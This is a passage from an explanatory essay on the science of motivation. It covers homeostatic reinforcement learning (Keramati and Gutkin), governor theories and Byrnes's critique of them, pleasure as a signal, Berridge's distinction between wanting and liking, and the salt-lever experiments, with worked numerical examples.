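Keramati and Gutkin rewrote Hull's idea so that a learning algorithm could use it. Picture a graph with one axis for each variable the body regulates, such as water, glucose and temperature. The body's current state is a point H on this graph, and its set points together make another point, H*. A drink or a meal moves the current state by some amount K. The drive is the distance that remains:

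D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all the variables. The reward of an outcome is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The numbers n and m control the shape of the drive function. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. For example, a hiker who is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food has a drive of √(4² + 3²) = 5.

| Deficits before | Drive before | She takes | Drive after | Reward |
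|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water 4, food 3 | 5 | 1 unit of water | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| Water 4, food 3 | 5 | 1 unit of food | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Water 0, food 3 | 3 | 1 unit of water | 3.16 | −0.16 |
| Water 0, food 3 | 3 | 1 unit of food | 2 | 1 |

Water is worth more than food to her at first because she lacks more of it. Once she has no water deficit, the same drink takes her past the set point, so its reward is negative. The table also shows that one need can lower the reward for meeting another. A unit of food is worth 1 to her when she is only hungry, but 0.53 when she is also thirsty.

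Straight-line distance wrongly implies that, if the hiker lacks only water, every unit is worth exactly 1 until she reaches the set point, however thirsty she is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive from a single deficit is the square of that deficit, so a unit of water is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to someone 4 units short and 1 to someone 1 unit short.

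The same curve makes the hiker averse to risk. If she is 4 units short, a guaranteed 2 units of water reduces her drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing gives an average reward of 8. Economists get risk aversion by assuming a utility curve that flattens as wealth rises. Here the curve flattens for a physical reason: each unit brings the body closer to having enough.

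In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of work on the model, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) link this to prospect theory, since the hiker is also averse to losses. Gaining a unit lowers her drive by 7, while losing one raises it by 25 − 16 = 9. But the match is only partial, because Kahneman and Tversky found that most people gamble to avoid a sure loss, and the hiker would not. A sure loss of 1 unit raises her drive by 9, while an even chance of losing 2 units or nothing raises it by 10 on average. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their drive function doesn't explain why attitudes to risk differ between gains and losses, and they warn against applying it directly to money.

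### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also stays as close as possible to its set points. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that later rewards count for less. A reward one step away counts for a fraction γ of its value, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. A series of actions takes the drive from D₀ through D₁, D₂ and so on, down to zero at the set point. The total discounted reward is

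(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. One term subtracts it, and the next term adds it back with a slightly smaller weight. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set point. The starting drive D₀ is the same for every path, and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the most reward also has the least deviation.

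Three paths from a drive of 5 show how this works when γ is 0.9.

| Drive at each step | Total discounted deviation | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 1 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 5 |

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bracketed term disappears. All three paths then earn a total reward of 5, including the one that doubles the drive before reducing it. An animal that didn't discount could come close to starving without lowering its total reward, because the rewards it earned on the way back to the set point would offset every punishment.

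Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk in the hills, where height represents drive. The walker's total descent minus her total climb depends only on where she starts and finishes. If early descents count for more, her best plan is to go down immediately and stay at the bottom until she has to climb to the pick-up point.

The algebra works only if each path ends at the set point, or continues indefinitely without the drive growing out of control, and each step's weight is the same fraction of the weight of the step before. Keramati and Gutkin say that their results also hold for other kinds of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. With those kinds, though, the two totals give different relative weights to early and late deviations, so the best path for one may not be the best for the other.

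The result also concerns only the ranking of paths, and the differences in value can be tiny. With γ at 0.999, the first path yields 4.999 and the third yields 4.990. A very patient animal that sometimes chose at random between options of similar value would hardly avoid the dangerous route.

Much of Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion follows from their definition of reward, as one of the journal's reviewers told them. If reward is a fall in deviation, it is not surprising that seeking reward reduces deviation. The two responded by adding the words "within this framework" to their claim. Their proof shows that if an animal's rewards are falls in drive, and it discounts the future, then ordinary reward learning will keep it healthy without a separate system. It does not show that animals seek only what their bodies need.

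Keramati and Gutkin also offered the result as an explanation of why animals discount the future at all. A reviewer found this "bizarre", because a body that reaches 45°C cannot return to 37°C, whatever reward the return would bring. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

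A simulation addressed the concern that a learner could reach a fatal state while still learning. A learner with no prior knowledge began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at each step. It rarely went far in the wrong direction, because long runs of the same random move are unlikely and each return made the bad direction less attractive. Among 100,000 such learners, each taking 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units, about twice the starting distance. Whether the learners would have survived depends on where the fatal limit lies. Real animals probably also inherit some fear of extreme states.

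### What the model reproduces

A rat that warms itself before it gets cold is hard to explain with Hull's theory, because it has no deficit to correct. Keramati and Gutkin's main example is a 1980 experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature fell well below normal, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up when the cue appeared.

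In the simulation, an agent that notices the cue can start warming up or do nothing. Warming up takes it away from its set point for a while, but it then cools less when the ethanol arrives. The total deviation is smaller, so it learns to warm up. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the model's parameters to the first eight days, then used them to predict what happened when the ethanol stopped and when it came back. This tested the model on data they had not used for fitting, but the test was small, with a single experiment and no new group of animals.

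The model handles food and drink that bypass the mouth by separating what an animal senses from what its body receives. The animal estimates what a mouthful contains from taste and smell, and this estimate determines the reward, while the actual contents change the body's state. Keramati and Gutkin tested this idea against a 1969 experiment with thirsty pigeons. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other.

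The birds that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then gradually stopped. The others never switched. In the model, pecking rises as the bird learns that the key brings water, and falls as its thirst goes away. A plain RL model explains only the rise, and a plain set-point model explains only the fall. When birds received part of their water by each route, the total amount determined when they stopped. This also fits the model, in which water delivered to the stomach reduces the deficit but adds nothing to the reward.

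Other findings concern how strongly animals want things. In one standard test, a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward, and researchers record the point at which it gives up. Rats keep going longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier. Needs also compete, as they do for the hiker. Thirst weakens responses for food, hunger reduces sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. These results agree with the model but only weakly support its particular formula, because Keramati and Gutkin chose n and m to give the formula these properties.

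Some of the model's predictions are riskier. Keramati and Gutkin predict that the value of a meal rises with its size and then falls, becoming negative when the meal goes far enough past the set point. Many earlier models multiply the size of a reward by the level of deprivation, so a bigger meal is always better for a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin also predict a short burst of extra lever presses when each press suddenly brings less food. The animal waits its usual time, gets too little, and presses repeatedly to make up the difference, whereas a simple set-point controller would move straight to the new rate.

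Yoshida and colleagues extend the model to cases in which the body's variables affect one another. During an infection, raising body temperature may be the quickest way to bring immune signals back to normal. A fever moves temperature away from its set point so that the total deviation over the illness is smaller. An agent will accept this if it looks ahead, but not if it only corrects its current errors.

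Allostasis is the idea that the body changes its targets to prepare for expected demands. Yoshida and colleagues argue that some behaviour that seems to come from a changing target can come from a fixed target and good predictions. They also describe a learner that knows how its own body works but not where to find food and water. This seems to describe most people, who can usually predict when they will next be hungry, even in an unfamiliar town. The review is partly an argument for the model by one of its inventors, and much of its evidence comes from simulations, which show that the model can produce the behaviour but not whether animals produce it in the same way.

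### Rewards that correct no deficit

Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories. If reward is a reduction in a bodily need, saccharin should not be rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin offer the plausible explanation that the sweet taste makes the animal overestimate how much nutrition it is getting. If this estimate is learned, saccharin's appeal should fade as the animal finds out that no energy follows, whereas if it is innate, the appeal could last indefinitely. A 2012 study by Beeler and colleagues, which Keramati and Gutkin cite, reported that taste without nutrition does not keep food reinforcing.

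Electrical self-stimulation of the brain is harder to explain as a mistake about nutrition. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their own brains. The current supplied no food or water and had no taste to mislead them. It may have directly activated the brain systems that normally signal reward, but if so, those systems can work without any reduction in a drive.

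Drive theory also has trouble explaining curiosity. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that monkeys would repeatedly take apart a mechanical puzzle that contained no food. The puzzle restores no obvious variable in the body, which makes it hard to defend drive theory by proposing a drive to explore with its own set point. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and they name social rewards and novelty as unsolved cases. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a second reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which AI researchers use to make agents explore. This would make the learner more realistic, but it would give up the claim that all reward is drive reduction.

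People also eat when they are full. *Motivated behaviour*, a University of Sussex textbook chapter, makes the general point that people don't eat only because they lack nutrition or drink only when they are dehydrated. One of the journal's editors raised obesity and drug use against Keramati and Gutkin's first draft, and they responded by adding a term for very tasty food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

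Here T is a bonus that does not depend on need. A simulated agent that began 50 units short of energy ate ordinary food until it reached its set point, but kept eating past it when the food carried a bonus.

When there is one variable and the drive is the square of the deficit, a bonus of T for each portion of size K has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With a bonus of 4 and portions of 1 unit, the agent eats as if its set point were 2 units higher. Keramati and Gutkin show that the bonus also has the same effect as if the agent underestimated its fullness by the same amount. So someone who keeps eating cake after dinner might enjoy the taste, have a higher set point, or be misreading her fullness, and we can't tell which from her eating alone.

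### Set points without a stored target

A variable can stay steady even if nothing in the system represents a target level for it. Suppose water runs into a tank at 5 litres a minute, and the tank leaks a tenth of its contents every minute. The water settles at 50 litres, because at that level the leak matches the inflow. If someone adds or removes a bucketful, the level returns to 50 litres. The tank behaves as if it had a target of 50 litres, but the inflow and the leak rate alone determine where the level settles.

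A settling point is a level that holds steady because inflow and outflow balance, without a stored target. *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (Berridge, 2004) discusses set points and settling points as separate concepts. They respond differently to a lasting change. If a tank drains in proportion to its level and has settled at 50 litres, permanently doubling the inflow raises the level to 100 litres, where it stays. A controller with a set point of 50 litres would open another drain to bring the level back down.

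Body weight might be held at a set point, or it might settle wherever the influences on it balance. Dewey, in *Summary*, a textbook overview of biological motives, says the idea of a set point for body fat comes from the same borrowing of homeostasis that produced Hull's theory. He also lists genes, the tastiness of food and habitual fidgeting among the influences on fat. On a settling-point view, these influences change how much energy the body takes in and uses. If food becomes tastier and people fidget less, weight rises to a new balance, and no stored target has to change.

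The hunger neurons of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, are a good test of how literally to take a set point. Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain's innate drives, describes one group, called AgRP/NPY neurons. Ghrelin, a hormone released by an empty stomach, excites them. Peptide YY, released by a full gut, and leptin, released by fat cells, inhibit them. When active, the neurons contribute to the feeling of hunger and make eating more attractive. They also affect how much pain the animal tolerates and how much energy it spends keeping warm.

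Byrnes accepts that feedback controls eating, since eating changes the signals that caused it. But he finds no clear set point, and no distinct part that subtracts the current level from a target. The neurons involved combine several signals, and how much an animal eats depends on the balance among them and on what food is available.

Temperature control fits the idea of a set point better, but even there the target may come from a balance between opposing signals. Keramati and Gutkin describe a model in which some neurons in the hypothalamus fire faster as the body warms, while others fire at a rate that doesn't depend on temperature. The first kind excites the cells that cause heat loss, and the second inhibits them. These effects cancel at about 37°C, so that temperature works as a set point, although hormones can move it.

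Keramati and Gutkin argue that the choice between a set point and a settling point is only a matter of description. They say one can write an energy function for a settling system, with its minimum at the level where the system comes to rest, and treat that function as the drive. For the tank, the function would be a curve with its minimum at 50 litres.

This works as long as conditions stay the same. When the inflow doubles, the minimum has to move to 100, and only someone who knows about the tap and the leak could predict this. A fitted drive function would therefore accurately predict how a person eats in her usual surroundings, but could fail when she moves to a city with different food. Whether her body defends a target matters for predicting how she eats there.

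### Can feedback control explain all motivation?

*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays by the pseudonymous writers Slime Mold Time Mold, builds on the set-point idea by treating feedback control as the basis of psychology. They told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the project grew out of a book on obesity, which led them to think about behaviour in terms of thermostats.

The basic unit of Slime Mold Time Mold's theory is a "governor". Like a thermostat, it senses a variable, compares it with a set point and acts to reduce the difference, called the error. For thirst, the variable is the concentration of the blood, and the human set point is around 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. Thirst is the error, and drinking reduces it to zero. They propose separate governors for being too hot and too cold, and probably several for hunger, since a person can crave salt as well as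 calories. They also treat fear, disgust and shame as errors in governors for danger, contamination and social standing.

Several governors can push for different actions at once. When someone wakes on a cold morning with a full bladder, one governor pushes her to get up, those for warmth and sleep push her to stay in bed, and another pushes against wetting the bed. In Slime Mold Time Mold's account, the governors vote, and she gets up when the bladder's error is large enough for its governor to outvote those for warmth and sleep.

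Keramati and Gutkin redefined reward, but Slime Mold Time Mold want to drop it. They imagine a mouse in a cage with a red lever that warms the cage and a blue lever that cools it. At first the cage is too hot. The mouse tries red, which makes things worse, and gives red a value of −1. It then tries blue, which helps, and gives blue a value of +1. It keeps pressing blue until the cage is too cold and the value of blue has fallen to 0. Now it presses neither lever, because it has learned that red is bad and blue is useless, even though it needs red to warm the cage. Slime Mold Time Mold conclude that the mouse should learn what each lever does to its temperature rather than how good each lever is.

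The argument works against a learner that ignores its internal state, but not against Keramati and Gutkin's learner, which can assign one value to pressing red when cold and another when hot. Slime Mold Time Mold reply to this kind of proposal that the mouse would have to learn thousands of values, one for every combination of circumstances. Keramati and Gutkin had noticed the same difficulty in their 2011 paper, and one of their solutions is close to what Slime Mold Time Mold recommend. The animal learns what an action brings, then uses its current deficits to work out how rewarding that would be.

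The two theories differ more over how needs combine. Keramati and Gutkin put all the deficits into one formula, so the values of water and food are on the same scale. Slime Mold Time Mold give each governor its own record of how actions affect its error, and the governors interact only through voting. But if each vote is as strong as the expected fall in that governor's error, and the votes are added together, the action with the highest total value wins. The mouse would then behave as if it had the single scale that Slime Mold Time Mold set out to remove. To predict something different, they would need a specific voting rule, and Byrnes notes that they admit they don't yet know how the selection works.

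In a long reply to the series, Byrnes agrees that people have innate drives and that finding them should be a priority for neuroscience. His own account separates the parts of the brain that learn from those with built-in reactions. In this account, hunger makes the thought of eating more attractive, and the brain then compares whole plans. A slightly hungry person stays on the sofa because going out has other drawbacks and she has something better to do.

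Byrnes defends reward by treating it as a signal in the brain. Slime Mold Time Mold point out that the first doughnut after work is rewarding and the tenth is not, so doughnuts have no fixed value. Byrnes answers that eating a doughnut when hungry and eating one when full are different events, and the brain can value them differently. Similarly, he argues that a cold mouse can learn to expect relief when it presses a lever, and that the expected relief is what has value.

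Byrnes's example of a person who doesn't drink now because she doesn't want to need the toilet later is harder to explain with governors. Her bladder governor has no error yet, so it is unclear why it would vote. Slime Mold Time Mold do allow governors to predict future errors, as when a person avoids something that will hurt, but they don't specify how much a governor learns while its error is zero. Byrnes also points out that people learn many things, such as how to spell, that don't belong to any particular governor.

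Animal experiments partly support both sides. In studies that Keramati and Gutkin reviewed in 2011, when an animal's needs changed, its deliberate actions often didn't adjust until it had tried the food or drink again in its new state. This doesn't fit well with a governor that has already learned what the action does and should change its vote as soon as its error changes. Yet an animal's learned reactions to cues often change at once, even if it has never had that food or drink in its current state. The brain can apparently do something like Slime Mold Time Mold's calculation, but doesn't use it for all behaviour.

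These models disagree most about pleasure. Slime Mold Time Mold hold that happiness occurs when a governor corrects an error, and that larger and faster corrections produce more of it. A cold, hungry and exhausted hiker is delighted to reach a warm lodge because she corrects many large errors at once. A glass of ice water on a hot day gives more pleasure drunk straight down than sipped over an hour. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, both ways of drinking reduce the drive by the same amount, so their rewards differ only because of discounting. Slime Mold Time Mold add that happiness fades after the correction, and that a person uses its level to choose between keeping her present habits and trying something new.

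Byrnes distinguishes pleasure, which is a feeling, from happiness, which is a mood. He proposes that pleasure is a signal that something good is happening now. Correcting an error is one important case, for which the English word is "relief", but he argues that it doesn't explain every pleasure. Eating a sundae might correct a shortage of sugar and fat, and a puppy's affection might correct a shortage of friendship. However, a beautiful view would have to correct a shortage of beautiful views, a joke a shortage of laughter, and heroin a shortage of heroin. These last explanations only restate that the person enjoyed something.

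Byrnes's argument is stronger. To defend the claim that there is a deficit behind every pleasure, Slime Mold Time Mold would have to identify the variable that a joke restores, and show that jokes give less pleasure to people who have recently heard many than to people who haven't. Some pleasures, including laughter, might pass that test, but the claim has content only if others could fail it. Byrnes's own definition isn't very informative either until someone explains what makes the brain treat an event as good, but it doesn't require a deficit behind every pleasure. Keramati and Gutkin also allow for pleasure without a deficit by including a bonus for tasty food.

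Slime Mold Time Mold's theory predicts that people whose needs are always met at once should feel little happiness, because they have few errors to correct. In support, they quote an account of London during the Blitz, when psychiatric admissions fell although experts had forecast up to four million breakdowns in England. But the war changed more than people's comfort. The same account describes patients who went from chronic illness to driving ambulances, and having something useful to do might have helped them. Byrnes doubts that comfort is a risk factor for depression and asks for statistics. He notes that depressive episodes often follow a misfortune such as a death in the family.

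They also disagree about what would show that a drive exists. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest testing whether people prefer iodised salt to plain salt, which might reveal a governor for iodine. Byrnes replies that people might like the taste because it reminds them of a favourite pizza. Even if they wanted iodised salt more when they were short of iodine, they could have learned over the years that they felt better after eating it. He would be convinced by a specific account of the neurons involved, and thinks that research on the AgRP/NPY hunger neurons and a 2025 study of a loneliness circuit in rodents both provide one. Most of the governors that Slime Mold Time Mold propose, including those for shame, disgust and hygiene, do not yet have such evidence.

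## Pain, pleasure and learned wanting

People might seek pleasure itself, whether or not every pleasure comes from relieving a deficit. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure are our "sovereign masters", which determine what we do and what we ought to do. Philosophers now call the first half of his claim psychological hedonism. On this view, the office worker goes to lunch because she expects to enjoy it, and stays at her desk if she expects missing her deadline to feel worse than being hungry.

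Bentham thought that the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. His use of certainty resembles the probabilities in expected utility theory, and his use of timing resembles the discounting in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

An old objection to hedonism is that pleasure often comes from getting what we want, so it can't be the thing we wanted. A mother is overjoyed when her sick daughter recovers. If joy were her only aim, a pill that made her falsely believe her daughter had recovered would do just as well, but most mothers would refuse it. A hedonist can reply that she refuses because the idea of taking the pill horrifies her. But that is a different theory, because it explains her choice by how she feels about each option now rather than by how much pleasure each would bring her later.

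Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, defends a modern theory close to Bentham's. He proposes that every situation a person can bring to mind carries some feeling, and that all her behaviour, apart from habits, moves her towards situations she expects to feel better and away from those she expects to feel worse. Someone writing a grant application might have in mind the joy of winning the grant, the shame of missing the deadline and her growing hunger. She keeps writing until the hunger becomes more vivid than the other two, then gets up to eat. Shenhav considers this an advantage over models that take a person's goal as given without explaining why she has it. But he defines feelings so broadly, including faint and fleeting ones, that it is hard to think of a choice without any, so researchers testing the theory have to measure feelings separately from choices.

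### How pleasure could teach

Most researchers who study learning instead treat pain and pleasure as signals from which the brain learns what to pursue. Once the brain has learned this, a person can pursue something without thinking about pleasure.

Suppose a boy hears the chime of an ice-cream van for the first time and then gets an ice cream. *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* scores a reward as 1, a neutral outcome as 0 and a punishment as −1. The chime starts with a value of 0, and the boy's learning rate is 0.2.

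The prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the chime's value rises to 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The second ice cream surprises him less, so the error is 0.8 and the chime's value rises to 0.36. After the third, the value is 0.488.

Value can also spread to earlier cues. In temporal-difference learning, the error includes the value of whatever the learner meets next:

error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present one

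where γ is the discount factor. On his fourth trip the boy turns into the van's street, which has no value for him yet, and hears the chime. With γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.488 − 0 = 0.44, so the street gains a value of 0.09 before he has eaten anything. Money, which drive theory had trouble explaining, could become valuable in the same way.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes reward prediction error as the dominant theory of what dopamine neurons do. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and many of the neurons that release it fire in a pattern that resembles prediction errors. They respond to an unexpected reward and, after training, to the cue that predicts it.

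The boy could use what he has learned in two ways. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) describes model-free learning as attaching a value to actions, and model-based learning as building an internal model of the world and using it to get more reward. Suppose the boy hears that the van now sells only liquorice, which he hates. If he uses a model, he loses interest at once, but if he relies on the stored value of the chime, he will keep running to the van until he has been disappointed a few times. People seem to combine the two, since Doody and colleagues found that model-based reasoning during a task can alter model-free values.

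### One stimulus, two feelings

The learning rule takes the size of each reward as given, but the same thing isn't always equally pleasant. In *Pleasure*, Cabanac (1991) reviews two decades of his experiments on this. People whose bodies were too cold found moderate heat on the skin pleasant and cold unpleasant, while people who were too hot reported the opposite. Once their temperature returned to normal, they felt fairly indifferent to both. Similarly, a flavour that was pleasant to a hungry person became neutral or unpleasant when she was full.

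This effect, which Cabanac called alliesthesia, means that pleasure is not a fixed property of a sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure makes the same point about experience in general, since a person can enjoy a taste less, or not at all, while its quality and intensity stay much the same.

Cabanac argued that pleasure tracks what the body needs, so it can guide behaviour without any knowledge of physiology. A labourer takes a break when he feels tired, without having to know his blood sugar. Cabanac also claimed that pleasure is the "common currency" in which people compare different needs. He thought a person adds up the pleasures and displeasures of each option and takes the one with the highest total.

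In Cabanac's best test, twelve people first played a video game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another session, they had no game and rated their pleasure or displeasure at the temperature as it fell from 25°C to 7°C. In a final session, they played the game as the temperature fell, and could leave whenever they liked. If they were adding up pleasure, they should leave when their displeasure at the cold exceeded their pleasure in the game. Cabanac used each person's ratings from the first two sessions to predict when this would happen. The predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.977. People typically stayed about five minutes longer than predicted, which he thought was the time they took to decide.

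Cabanac collected the ratings and the choices in different sessions, so he was not simply inferring pleasure from behaviour. However, the group was small (twelve people), and the predicted times ranged from five minutes to over an hour, a wide range that makes a high correlation easier to get. His experiments with money are weaker evidence. People endured cold or painful muscle contractions for longer when he paid them more, but he only assumed that they stopped when the displeasure exceeded the pleasure of the expected payment.

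Rats made similar trades when Cabanac and a colleague gave them ordinary food in a warm shelter and tastier food 16 metres away, at −15°C in moving air. The rats ran out repeatedly and ate up to half of the day's food there, although some got frostbite. They had no need to go out, so a theory based only on calories and warmth would not predict this.

Cabanac concluded that pleasure is what economists mean by utility, and that he had found a way to measure it. If so, a person's utilities depend on the state of her body, and a ranking of baths by temperature alone will be wrong once she warms up. He also extended his theory to dieting, reading dull books and making sacrifices for relatives, arguing that in each case a larger pleasure outweighs the displeasure. His experiments don't support that extension, because nobody had rated those pleasures.

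Shenhav doubts that people need a common currency. People have trouble summoning a feeling for the difference between having sushi and having tacos. He suggests that the feelings attached to each option may influence actions directly and in parallel, without first being converted into one number.

### Wanting without liking

Bentham and Cabanac both assumed that people are drawn to things in proportion to the pleasure they expect. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued for decades that the brain produces the attraction and the pleasure separately. He calls them "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he means brain processes that can operate without conscious feelings.

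Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge measures it from their faces. A rat that gets sugar water in its mouth sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. A bitter taste makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used rats' facial reactions to tastes to test whether dopamine produces pleasure. They studied rats after a toxin had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in brain areas important for reward. Such rats don't feed themselves and will starve even with food around them. Yet their faces still showed normal liking for sugar, and they could still learn to dislike a taste that had made them ill. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is not necessary for pleasure or for learning about it. They proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience",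 which makes them attractive and hard to ignore.

Brain stimulation experiments also suggest that wanting and liking are separate. According to the philosophy paper *Liking versus Wanting*, stimulating one area makes an animal show more enjoyment of its food without eating more of it. Stimulating another makes it eat more vigorously and work harder for food without showing more enjoyment. The paper also discusses patients from the 1970s and 1980s who could press a button to send current through electrodes in their brains. They pressed it almost continually, and researchers at first thought they had found a pleasure centre. Later reviewers noticed that the patients showed little enjoyment and reported mainly an urge to press again. The animal evidence is more important, because there were only a few of these patients and they were seriously ill.

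In humans, the distinction between wanting and pleasure is mainly used to explain addiction. Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system overreact to the drug and its cues. Craving then grows even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before, and perhaps less. This would explain why some addicts go to great lengths for a drug that they say they no longer enjoy and don't expect to enjoy.

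*Liking versus Wanting* points out that an addict who usually injects a drug will snort it if he has to, which habit doesn't easily explain, because habits are tied to particular movements. Cabanac and Shenhav would suggest that he wants relief from his craving. The paper replies that he is distressed because he already has the goal of taking the drug and can't reach it, so the distress can't be the source of the goal. This is a good reply for the start of a craving, but after that the distress could well give him another reason to end it.

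### The salt lever

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the next step to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that bodily state affects the appeal of cues as well as rewards. The smell of baking would then attract a hungry person more than a full one. But the hungry person has usually smelled baking while hungry many times before, and may have learned how good it is to eat in that state. To rule this out, researchers need to test an animal in a bodily state it has never experienced.

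Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied salt deficiency, which laboratory rats never normally experience. They fitted 12 rats with a tube into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran into the rat's mouth. A different lever on the opposite wall came out before sugar water was delivered. A third lever was followed by nothing.

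The rats hated the salt. They learned to turn away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. But they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe sodium loss. The next day they showed the rats the levers without delivering any salt or sugar. The rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, but the first time its lever appeared, they went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

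The rats liked the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not just made them more active or fonder of levers. When the researchers delivered the salt later that day, the rats showed signs of enjoyment 40 times as often as before. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

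The experiment does not separate wanting from liking as cleanly as the dopamine studies do. More than 80 percent of the rats licked their paws or stuck out their tongues at the salt lever before any salt came. A hedonist could therefore say that the rats, in their new state, found the prospect of salt pleasant and acted on that feeling, though not that they were pursuing a pleasure they remembered.

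Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats are less active than normal when the animals taste salt, but after sodium depletion they respond more strongly to salt than to sugar. The paper adds that salt may be the only food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on what its body needs. Animals may have an inborn mechanism for finding salt that doesn't extend to other things.

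### Why stored values fail, and what works

Suppose each dose of salt is worth −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the lever's value falls to −0.2 after one pairing, −0.36 after two, and almost −1 after 50. In this model only experience can change the lever's value, so the injections don't affect it. When the lever appears on the test day, its value is still almost −1 and the rat should run away.

If the rat saw the lever without the salt, the lever's value would rise only slowly. The first time, the error would be 0 − (−1) = 1, and the value would rise from −1 to −0.8. After ten presentations, it would be about −0.11. It could approach zero, but it couldn't become positive until the rat tasted the salt and enjoyed it.

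Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula in which the current state of the brain alters the learned value. If we leave out later rewards, it is

wanting = learned value + log κ

In the rat's normal state, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever's value stays at −1. If sodium depletion raises κ to 10, the logarithm is 2.3 and the lever's value rises to 1.3. But the same addition would raise the useless third lever's value to 2.3, and the rats ignored that lever. The formula fits only if κ rises for salt cues alone, so the brain must have recorded that this lever signals salt.

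Millidge and colleagues build that record into their model. Their learner keeps a separate prediction for each kind of reward, and multiplies each prediction by its current need for that reward:

total value = Σ need for reward i × predicted amount of reward i

In the table, sugar always has a weight of 1, and salt's weight changes from −1 to 1 when the rat is short of sodium.

| Lever | Predicted salt | Predicted sugar | Value in normal state | Value when depleted |
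|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matches all three levers. The learner needs to have learned how much salt to expect, but it doesn't have to imagine the salt arriving. A fully model-based learner would also succeed if it remembered that the lever leads to a salty taste and worked out what that taste would be worth now. A learner that uses a successor representation, which stores how often each situation tends to follow every other, would succeed too, but it needs more memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, Millidge and colleagues' learner stored 108 numbers and the successor representation stored 1,296. Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation can also reverse the lever's value if the animal has learned what the lever brings and not just how good it was.

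There is some evidence that the brain predicts different rewards separately. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted either juice or banana. Seven neurons responded differently to the two foods in a way that the monkey's preferences would not fully explain, a result they call preliminary. In another experiment, rats ate their fill of one of two foods, and seeing the lever for that food then triggered less dopamine release. This happened on the first trial, before the rats could have learned that the food was now less rewarding, so the effect is not limited to salt.

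The model doesn't easily explain how need affects learning. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than fish that encountered it while full, which suggests that animals learn less about rewards they don't need. Millidge and colleagues can account for this by making learning depend on need. But the rats in the salt experiment learned about salt well when they didn't need it, so either strong dislike also speeds up learning or salt is an exception.

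### What rats have to learn by tasting

Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, found that animals often can't do what the salt rats did. *Liking versus Wanting* describes his work with Bernard Balleine, in which rats learned to pull a chain for food. The researchers then put the rats in a state that would make the food disgusting to them. The rats kept pulling hard as long as no food came, and stopped only after they encountered the food again and found it disgusting.

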